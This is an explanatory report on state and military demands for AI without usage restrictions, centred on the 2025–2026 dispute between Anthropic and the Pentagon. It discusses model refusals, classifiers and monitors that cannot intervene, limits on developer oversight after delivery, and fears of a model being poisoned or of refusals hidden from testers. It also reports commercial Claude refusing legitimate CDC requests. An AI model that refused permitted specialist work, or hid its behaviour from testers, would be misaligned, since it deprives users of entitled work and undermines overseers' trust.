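# State and Military Demands for AI Without Usage Restrictions

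## How developers limit what governments do with their models

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police forces buy AI models from private companies, and these models are often similar to the ones behind public chatbots. The companies restrict how their models are used. They can train a model to decline certain requests, and they can prohibit certain uses by contract. Since autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since that September) has pressed suppliers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal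 agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

When an agency wants to use a model for something legal that the developer forbids, the contract may settle who is in the right. Whether the agency can go ahead anyway depends on who can see the use and who can stop it, which varies with the technical arrangement.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a Pentagon intelligence agency has phone location records for an American city, which the agency bought from a data broker. The analyst asks a model to find every phone present at two anti-government demonstrations, identify its owner, and list the people each owner met in the following week. The agency's lawyers have cleared the work. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that current US law lets the government acquire such data in bulk and analyse it with AI, even where the result amounts to mass surveillance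 of citizens. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, its standard list of forbidden uses, prohibits the request. The policy bars customers from tracking people by location or associations without their consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data".

### Training, classifiers and contract terms

The developer's first chance to stop the analyst is during training, before it sells anything, when it can teach the model to refuse certain kinds of requests. If the training works, the analyst gets a refusal instead of a list, wherever the model runs. The analyst and anyone who keeps the agency's logs can see the refusal, but the developer may never learn of it.

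Training also lets through some prohibited requests and blocks some legitimate ones. The model receives little more than the text of the request, so an analyst who asks about two sets of coordinates without mentioning a demonstration may well get an answer. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Internet Governance Project cites the refusals as evidence that controls inside a model miss the context of real work.

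If a model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters, a government agency's own engineers can retrain it to remove refusals. If the model is closed, the agency normally has to ask the developer to change it. Even the developer cannot patch a model like ordinary software. The US District Court noted that changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one.

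A classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs and may block either. On the commercial version of Claude, such safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The analyst's request for the protesters' names could trigger one. The developer would then know of the request and be able to stop it, but only if it runs the classifier and has set it up to block requests. The court found a much weaker arrangement on Claude Gov, the models Anthropic makes for national security customers, where a monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

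Anthropic's usage policy relies on customers' promises to follow it. Under the standard policy, the company may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or terminate its access. The policy also lets Anthropic agree different terms with governments where it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping the bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the version that applied to Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Throughout this period, Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

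Whether an analyst breaks the contract can depend on small differences in wording. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* contrasted Anthropic's broad limit on domestic surveillance with OpenAI's usage policy at the time, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Under OpenAI's wording, an agency could argue that monitoring approved by its lawyers was authorised. Even when a contract clearly forbids a use, someone has to detect the violation. The US District Court described Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work as a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

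### Where the model runs, and how an agency gets it

Whether a developer learns of a breach depends mainly on whose computers run the model. A developer that runs the model in its own cloud can log requests, run and update classifiers, and close accounts. OpenAI relies on this control in its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the arrangement as cloud-only, with security-cleared staff involved and OpenAI controlling the safety software. If the model runs on the customer's own machines, such as an on-site server or a drone's computer, only the customer can see requests or stop them.

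Most of the difficult cases fall between those two, with the model running on a third company's cloud. Even in ordinary commerce, this arrangement can limit what the developer sees. Under the terms that Anthropic (2024) set for customers using Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's use, but no customer content. It would see the analyst's request only as a small increase in that volume.

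One way agencies buy models is to contract with the developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for unclassified work, to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the service, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*.

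The other route is through a contractor that already operates inside secure networks. Firms that supply software for high-security government work need formal accreditation, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) explained, and few have it at the upper levels. One is Palantir, a data-analysis company that also runs the military's Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting. In November 2024, with support from Amazon's cloud business, it began offering Claude in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud grade for information up to Secret. A press release on Business Wire called Palantir the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. Anthropic's usage policy binds agencies that use Claude this way only indirectly, because Anthropic's agreement is with Palantir.

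Secrecy also removes most of the developer's remaining ways to see how its model is used. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how contractors connect a commercial model to classified files. The files stay in an isolated library that holds only what a given analyst has clearance to read. When the analyst types a question, the system searches the library and passes the relevant passages to the model, which runs on secure servers and uses them to write an answer. Many systems delete the questions and answers at the end of the session. This design is meant to keep secrets out of the model's training data and away from people without clearance, but it also keeps them from the developer. In the invented case, the location records, the question and the finished list of protesters would all stay inside the network, where only people working for the agency or its contractor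 could see them.

The developer can then only ask how its model was used. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. A developer that asks how a customer uses its model may therefore lose the customer's trust, even if, as here, it later says it has no objection.

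A developer's last resort is to withdraw service, but its ability to do so depends on where the model runs. A developer that hosts the model can cut off a user within minutes. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. Anthropic could not cut off access to Claude on the classified networks that used it. The US District Court found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic could decline to supply the next version or go to court, but the delivered copy would keep working in the meantime.

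A developer's withdrawal has less effect when the government has other suppliers. Until early 2026, Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings. By 1 May, the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to classified use of models from eight other companies. Replacing Claude still took effort. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model was simple, but each integration built around it had to be removed piece by piece, and users had to learn a new model's faults (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A developer that withdraws ends its own part in surveillance, but an analyst can make the same request to a competitor's model and will get the information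 unless that company has kept a similar limit.

### Why states object

Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, has given the fullest explanation of the Pentagon's worry, which begins with reliability in the field. The question about the Maduro raid made him wonder what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation and left troops at risk. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in December 2025 Michael had already asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to help against hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that the answer outraged him. In a later court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception. The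 US District Court saw no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Whatever the company intended, though, a rule that can be lifted only by calling the company is a serious defect for a commander.

Officials also fear losing the model altogether or receiving a corrupted one. Michael raised the possibility that a hostile developer might "poison the model" so that it failed or misled its military users, and his memorandum of March 2026 warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. This was technically the weakest part of his case, because Anthropic cannot access a delivered model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before use. The government also backed away from the claim in court. The worry about refusals is stronger, since trained refusals are part of the delivered model and testers cannot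 try every prompt that might come up in a war.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in a separate case upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the measure, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

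The obvious way to avoid depending on a single supplier is to buy from several, and Michael has said that the Pentagon should have done so regardless of the quarrel. But if all the suppliers had the same restriction, the analyst's request would still be blocked. That may be part of why Michael wanted every company on the "same exact terms".

The complaints are also about who has the authority to set limits. Michael told DefenseScoop that Congress passes laws on surveillance and agencies write the rules that apply them, and that a company adding its own rules takes a decision that belongs to elected government. "That is not democratic," he said. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, connects this to operations, arguing that the military cannot be sure what it can count on if a supplier reserves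 control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system.

### What the limits are for

Some restrictions are meant to stop a small group from gaining control that others can no longer check or reverse, as well as to prevent accidents. These are anti-concentration limits. A ruler who wants to escape elections and courts has always needed many people to help, from clerks who keep files on the opposition to soldiers who clear the streets. Some of these people refuse or leak information, which has been a check on power. A model that does the clerks' work for a handful of officials removes part of that check, unless the model refuses or its developer can step in. Bans on mass domestic surveillance are the clearest example, since a government would want a list of protesters before moving against its opponents. Amodei made this argument in a January 2026 essay, calling for "bright red lines" within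 democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". OpenAI's rule against using its models for "social credit" systems is a similar limit.

Developers set other limits for different reasons. A reliability limit applies when the model makes too many mistakes for the job, which is what Anthropic said about today's models and fully autonomous weapons. It should lapse once tests show that the model is good enough. An anti-concentration limit becomes more pressing as the model improves, because an accurate list of protesters is more dangerous than a sloppy one. An ethical limit covers what a company will not take part in, however well the model works and whoever is in power. Anthropic's description of mass surveillance as a "violation of fundamental rights" most naturally reads as an ethical objection. One clause can have more than one of these grounds. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that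 AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon could address the concern about Claude's behaviour with better testing, but not the one about the law.

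## From refusing military work to seeking it, 2018 to 2025

Several AI developers loosened their limits on military use before any government forced them to. Google adopted the best-known limits in 2018, after its staff protested a drone contract, and dropped its bans on weapons and some surveillance in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta relaxed their rules in 2024.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to find and label objects in the footage, such as vehicles and buildings, so analysts could pick out targets for strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company tried to conceal its role by working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal.

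Maven's early results were poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Maven later helped them somewhat, although more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Most Google employees learned of the contract from press reports in March 2018. Over 4,000 of them signed a letter, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics wrote to demand that Google end the contract. Managers had played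 down the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. According to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. In this account, Google's decision depended on the backlash, which could change.

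The same month, Google published AI principles that named four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"; technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"; technology likely to cause overall harm; and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google also said in the principles that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

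This was much narrower than what the staff had asked for. It may not even have covered Maven, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling objects in video is analysis rather than injury. Google's own reviewers were responsible for interpreting the principles, so they would have decided whether Maven was covered.

Maven continued without Google's staff, though for a time it still used Google's technology. In early 2019 a Google executive told employees that another company would take over the work and run part of it on Google's basic cloud service, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, which the new company maintained until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

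Google's staff got the company out of Maven, but the Pentagon kept building the system, and Palantir became the main supplier. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

One member of the Maven team has argued that ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Maven had no part in the strike. The claim is hard to establish, because the strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended and nobody can say whether the software would have recognised the civilians. But the team member is right that better identification of targets can protect bystanders, and the complete ban demanded in the staff letter would have given up that benefit.

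### The policy changes of 2024 and early 2025

OpenAI and Google loosened their rules by deleting prohibitions, while Anthropic and Meta kept their prohibitions but exempted selected government customers.

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |
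| Anthropic, June 2024 | General standards for "all users" | The same standards, with contractual exceptions for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" by selected agencies |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for military, warfare, nuclear or espionage purposes | The ban remains, but Meta offers Llama to US agencies and contractors "working on national security applications" |
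| Google, February 2025 | No weapons and no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned uses; "appropriate human oversight" in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses without announcing it, in a general rewrite of its policy page. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the deletion. A company spokesman first said that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

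The ban on weapons remained, but Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording left room to support the military systems around a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new policy emphasised legality over safety, although much of what armies do is lawful. But the old ban may have been weaker than it looked, since OpenAI declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether the company would enforce it.

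Anthropic's exceptions were more limited. The foreign intelligence work it had in mind included combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The exceptions applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2" on the company's own scale of risk, so they did not automatically extend to more dangerous models. But outsiders cannot tell from the published policy what a given agency may do. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an analysis of the terms, points out that Anthropic has no public mechanism for disclosing which exceptions it has granted.

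Llama is an open-weight model, so Meta restricted American defence contractors through its licence, which Mobile World Live described as prohibiting military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta approved Llama's use by US national security agencies and by contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, gave as examples Oracle, which was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI, which was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

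Google's change in February 2025 went furthest, because it removed the commitments that the Maven protest had produced. Google's *AI Principles* now call for pursuing projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The old principles contained a similar test, but they also ruled out some uses regardless of its result. Google can now weigh a weapons project like any other. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC called this breaking a promise.

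### Competition, money and the staff

Google and Meta both cited international competition to justify their decisions. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that China and other competitors were racing to develop their own open models. He expected one open standard to spread around the world and wanted it to be American.

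This is a good argument for letting a democracy's armed forces make some use of AI. A complete ban on military use also rules out work that few people object to, such as Oracle's work on maintenance documents. With an open-weight model, the ban mostly restrains those who respect it, as Lockheed Martin would, because a hostile army could download Llama and ignore Meta's licence.

The argument is much weaker for Google's surveillance rule. The rule barred only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, so a democracy could have respected it and still competed with China. If democracies should lead because they value freedom and human rights, a supplier's refusal to help any government violate those rights is consistent with that reason. Google did not explain in its post why it had to drop this limit. Of the limits the four companies gave up, this one came closest to an anti-concentration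 limit, whereas the bans on weapons and warfare were mainly ethical.

Critics suspected commercial motives. The Intercept described the Pentagon work that OpenAI's old policy had ruled out as extremely lucrative, and *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) tied Meta's decision to its campaign for open models. Money was surely part of the reason, but it cannot by itself explain why Google chose differently in 2025, because the company had expected large sums from Maven in 2018 and gave them up anyway.

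Google's staff lost much of their power during this period. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers. She also said that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after a protest against a contract with Israel (Fortune, 2024). The company said that they had physically impeded colleagues and refused to leave.

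That August, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the AI laboratory's staff, reportedly asked Google to end its military contracts. According to the TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*, they believed the contracts already violated the 2018 principles, because Google's cloud business was selling AI developed at DeepMind to armed forces. Six months later Google removed the weapons and surveillance bans, and in 2026 another staff letter failed to stop a new Pentagon agreement.

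Weaker staff leverage explains Google's reversal better than it explains the others. Published accounts of the changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not describe a staff revolt as the origin of the earlier rules. The change of president cannot explain the whole trend either, because these three companies changed their rules while Joe Biden was president, Meta on the day before the 2024 election. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google acted weeks after its chief executive attended Trump's inauguration, which may have influenced the timing.

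The most likely explanation combines these causes. The companies had commercial and political reasons to work with the military, and the people at Google who had once deterred the company from such work could no longer do so. Each company could also change its rules without the consent of anyone outside it. Google had called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research, yet by April 2024 its list of banned applications carried a note that the list "may evolve".

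A company needs some freedom to revise its rules, because the first version is often clumsy. OpenAI's old wording, for example, would have excluded defensive cybersecurity work for the Pentagon. But the same freedom lets a company remove a rule that protects the public, and it can do so just when the rule becomes expensive to keep. A limit set only by company policy is therefore a poor safeguard against a customer with a great deal to offer.

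### The Pentagon contracts of July 2025

By the summer of 2025 the leading developers were openly seeking defence work. OpenAI started a dedicated government programme in June (OpenAI, 2025) and won its Pentagon award the same month. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) presented its awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI together. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with some independence. The office's head said that commercial AI would serve warfighting as well as intelligence and office work. OpenAI had deleted its ban on "military and warfare" about a year and a half earlier.

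The $200 million ceilings are a poor guide to what the companies earned. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The contract database HigherGov still listed the award's potential value at about $2 million after the Pentagon had extended it to June 2027. As with Maven, the first payment was small compared with what might follow. Given its revenue, OpenAI probably wanted a place in the Pentagon's future systems more than the initial fee.

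The contracts also made the remaining limits legally binding on the customer, unlike a public policy, which a company can rewrite alone. The customer can still ask for new terms and go to another supplier if the company refuses. In 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded the removal of those restrictions when the two sides renegotiated the contract, and Anthropic refused.

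## Versions of models made for government use

A model can refuse an agency's requests even when the contract allows any lawful use, so the dispute over limits also covers how developers train the models they sell to governments. When the Pentagon told Anthropic to give up its usage restrictions in autumn 2025, the company was already supplying a version of Claude that refuses less.

### Refusals at the CDC

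Commercial Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The August 2026 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe those prompts, but the problem was probably that people who study dangerous diseases ask questions a developer would not want its model to answer for a stranger.

Anthropic said that it worked promptly to make the model suit the CDC's "mission and expertise", but the repair may have been slower than that suggests. In emails with the Pentagon that began in December 2025, Anthropic still described the problem as "almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly as a reason to distrust the company, but the court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or disliked the solution. The incident is better evidence that a product built for the general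 public can refuse legitimate requests from specialists.

### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

Anthropic built Claude Gov, its set of models for national security customers, partly to avoid such refusals. The Pentagon began using them in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic's public announcement that June, said the company had built them using direct feedback from agencies. The models handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain foreign languages better than the commercial version, and they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

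It makes sense for these customers' models to refuse classified material less often. Most members of the public who paste a secret document into a chatbot should not have it, so it makes sense for a commercial model to refuse, but an intelligence analyst handles such documents all day. Anthropic's changes went beyond classified documents. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit in March, lists military operations and threat analysis among the requests that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse. The complaint also states that Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

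Neither the announcement nor the court's order specifies which requests Claude Gov still refuses. That gap matters most for surveillance of Americans, because a request to map a protest movement can look much like a request to map a foreign spy ring, and both may involve classified files. Training a model to help readily with spy rings could make it readier to help with protest movements, unless the developer also trains it to tell them apart.

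Anthropic also gave up most of its ability to catch a mistake, because the monitor on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which the company cannot read. If the analyst in the hypothetical case asked Claude Gov for a list of protesters and the model complied, the analyst would receive the list even if the request had a high risk score. The record might help an inspector or a judge later, if the agency kept it and let them see it.

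Before the dispute, the Pentagon did not treat Claude Gov's usage restrictions as a security risk. Its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, authorised Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified work. That August the General Services Administration and Anthropic announced a deal to supply Claude Gov, which was made for intelligence and defence agencies, to civilian departments, Congress and the courts as well.

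### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude Gov model to a Pentagon system, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It told an appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The model is also static, meaning that its parameters do not change after delivery and it does not learn from use. It therefore cannot "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduces new data, a risk Emil Michael had warned about in his March memorandum.

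Anthropic can add or remove a refusal only by supplying a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

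These facts come from declarations by Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon has access to the systems and was well placed to refute any false claims, and the court noted that the government offered no evidence against the executives. Instead, the government changed its argument. In mid-March Michael was still warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions, and by the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

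The fear of a corrupted new version is harder to dismiss. As Anthropic's complaint acknowledges, a model picks its answers from a range of probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A model that passes a test may fail it later, and a developer might be able to hide a refusal from testers. The district court considered this risk hypothetical because many other software suppliers could also hide something in an update and nothing suggested that Anthropic would. The appeals court that upheld the blacklisting took the fear more seriously. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised.

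Inside a classified network that the developer cannot see, trained refusals are the only technical limit it has left, but the Pentagon says it fears refusals that block authorised work. The developer could reduce this conflict by telling the customer before delivery what the model will refuse to do, so that testers can check the refusals and commanders can plan around them. A disclosed refusal is not sabotage, but it would still be unwelcome to a customer that wants no refusals of lawful work, and that customer could reject the model.

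### Police work that Anthropic would not support

Retraining a model does not help a customer when the developer objects to the work itself. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. The company would not make an exception for certain tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. Its policy restricted how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. Anthropic itself refused these requests, whereas at the CDC, Claude had refused work that Anthropic was happy to support.

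The account comes from two senior officials who spoke anonymously, and Anthropic declined to comment. One official objected that the company was passing moral judgement on how police agencies do their jobs. The officials also worried that Anthropic enforced its policy selectively based on its politics, and that vague wording let it interpret the rules broadly. The restriction also caused practical problems for some contractors, because Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

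The strongest of these complaints is that the policy was vague. Albergotti found that it did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement, where watching a suspect with a judge's permission is routine. Contractors therefore could not easily predict what the policy would allow, and if it covered searching one suspect's phone under a warrant, it blocked much work that poses no threat to democratic government. The charge of political bias has less support. The article describes Anthropic's position as long-standing, and although a company can apply an old rule unfairly, the article gives no example of Anthropic allowing one agency what it denied another.

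Albergotti compared Claude with Microsoft Office, whose maker does not ask whether an agency uses Excel to count weapons or pencils. The comparison explains why officials found the restrictions strange, but it is less persuasive as an argument against them, because Claude can read thousands of files and select people for a list, which a spreadsheet cannot do.

### The Pentagon's order for "objective" models

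In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". He gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days, until early April, to establish benchmarks (standard sets of scored test questions) for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for procurement. Unlike a contract clause, a benchmark used this way can shape a model before the supplier signs, because a developer that wants the sale has to train for the test.

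Hegseth did not define objectivity, so it is unclear whether a refusal would count as a failure. An armed force has good reason to reject a model that skews a casualty estimate to suit its developer's politics. If the benchmark measures only that kind of distortion, a model could pass it and still refuse to compile a list of protesters, since a refusal is not a false answer. But an official could also treat a refusal on moral grounds as ideological tuning, because the user gets no truthful response. The narrower reading fits the memorandum better, because Hegseth addressed limits on lawful military use in a separate sentence about usage policies and did not mention refusals.

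He also wanted new models deployed quickly. The strategy calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the training that makes a model follow human intentions). It lists testing and evaluation among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Leaving troops with an outdated model does have real disadvantages. But the Pentagon's own tests are its main protection against the tampering that Michael warned about two months later, and a department worried about tampered updates would normally want more time to test them.

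In practice the Pentagon has moved more slowly. One of the strategy's lead projects was GenAI.mil, a chatbot service that launched with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two models were added on 31 August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) says the OpenAI product went through months of security testing, even for unclassified work. Approving a model for the first time probably takes longer than approving an update to one already in service, so the 30-day target may still be realistic for later versions.

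Both newcomers are government editions, which TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* names as ChatGPT Mil, an everyday assistant, and Grok for Government. In September, Vincent wrote of early deployments of "military-tuned" models across the Pentagon. It is not clear from these labels alone how much the developers changed the models. A military edition might differ from the public one only in its hosting and security, or it might refuse less, as Claude Gov does. OpenAI says it keeps control of the classifiers that check its models under its Pentagon agreement. If so, it would have a stronger position than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

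### Open-weight models

An agency that dislikes a developer's refusals can also choose an open-weight model, which its own engineers can run and turn into a special version without the consent of the model's developer. That developer cannot cut off access. It may still forbid some uses in its licence, as Meta did with Llama, but it cannot see breaches.

American companies now sell this arrangement to the government. In June 2026 Palantir introduced an AI engine built on Nemotron, a family of open models from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a way for US agencies to deploy and control open models in "sovereign" environments, meaning systems under their own authority. An agency that already works with Palantir can get a model it controls without finding a new contractor. A government with no willing domestic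 supplier could download a Chinese open-weight model.

An agency that wants this kind of control has to provide the computers, adapt the model and find its faults, or pay a contractor to do so. The developer of a closed model would otherwise do much of this work. The agency may also have to accept a weaker model. Officials tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for as long as they did partly because Claude was so good, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" three days before the Pentagon broke with the company.

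A closed developer's bargaining power therefore depends on how much better its model is at the particular job. A government planning a complex cyber operation may accept some restrictions to get a better model. The advantage is probably worth much less to the analyst with the location records, because matching phones to names and listing whom each owner met is mostly database work, and an open model some way behind the best could well be good enough for the rest.

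## The "any lawful use" clause and the limits that law provides

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's buyers to stop accepting developers' limits on how it uses AI, so even a developer with a much better model may be unable to bargain for them. He wanted contracts to let the Pentagon do anything with AI that the law allows. The protection that remains under such a contract depends on what the law forbids and who can enforce it.

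### The January memorandum

Hegseth gave the order in the AI strategy of 9 January, which also demanded "objective" models. He addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders, combatant commanders and agency heads. The strategy directs the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The 180-day deadline passed on 8 July. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

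He gave general reasons, describing military AI as a race in which speed wins and telling officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". He did not mention any operation that a usage policy had obstructed. In a speech three days later, quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he defined responsible AI as truthful AI used securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department".

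Because the order covers any contract for AI services, it also affects contractors that resell a developer's model. Palantir, for example, cannot give the Pentagon wider rights to Claude than Anthropic has given Palantir. A contractor in that position would have to get the developer's consent or switch to another model.

The Pentagon had not released its wording by February, according to Inside Government Contracts. It does not appear to have published a standard clause since, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the July deadline. The standard has still spread through individual agreements. OpenAI accepted it within hours of Hegseth's move to blacklist Anthropic, as OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* noted, in a deal that also contains terms on surveillance and weapons. Small differences between agreements could matter a good deal. One person told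 Breaking Defense that the effect of a June presidential memorandum on the subject "depends on the contract you write".

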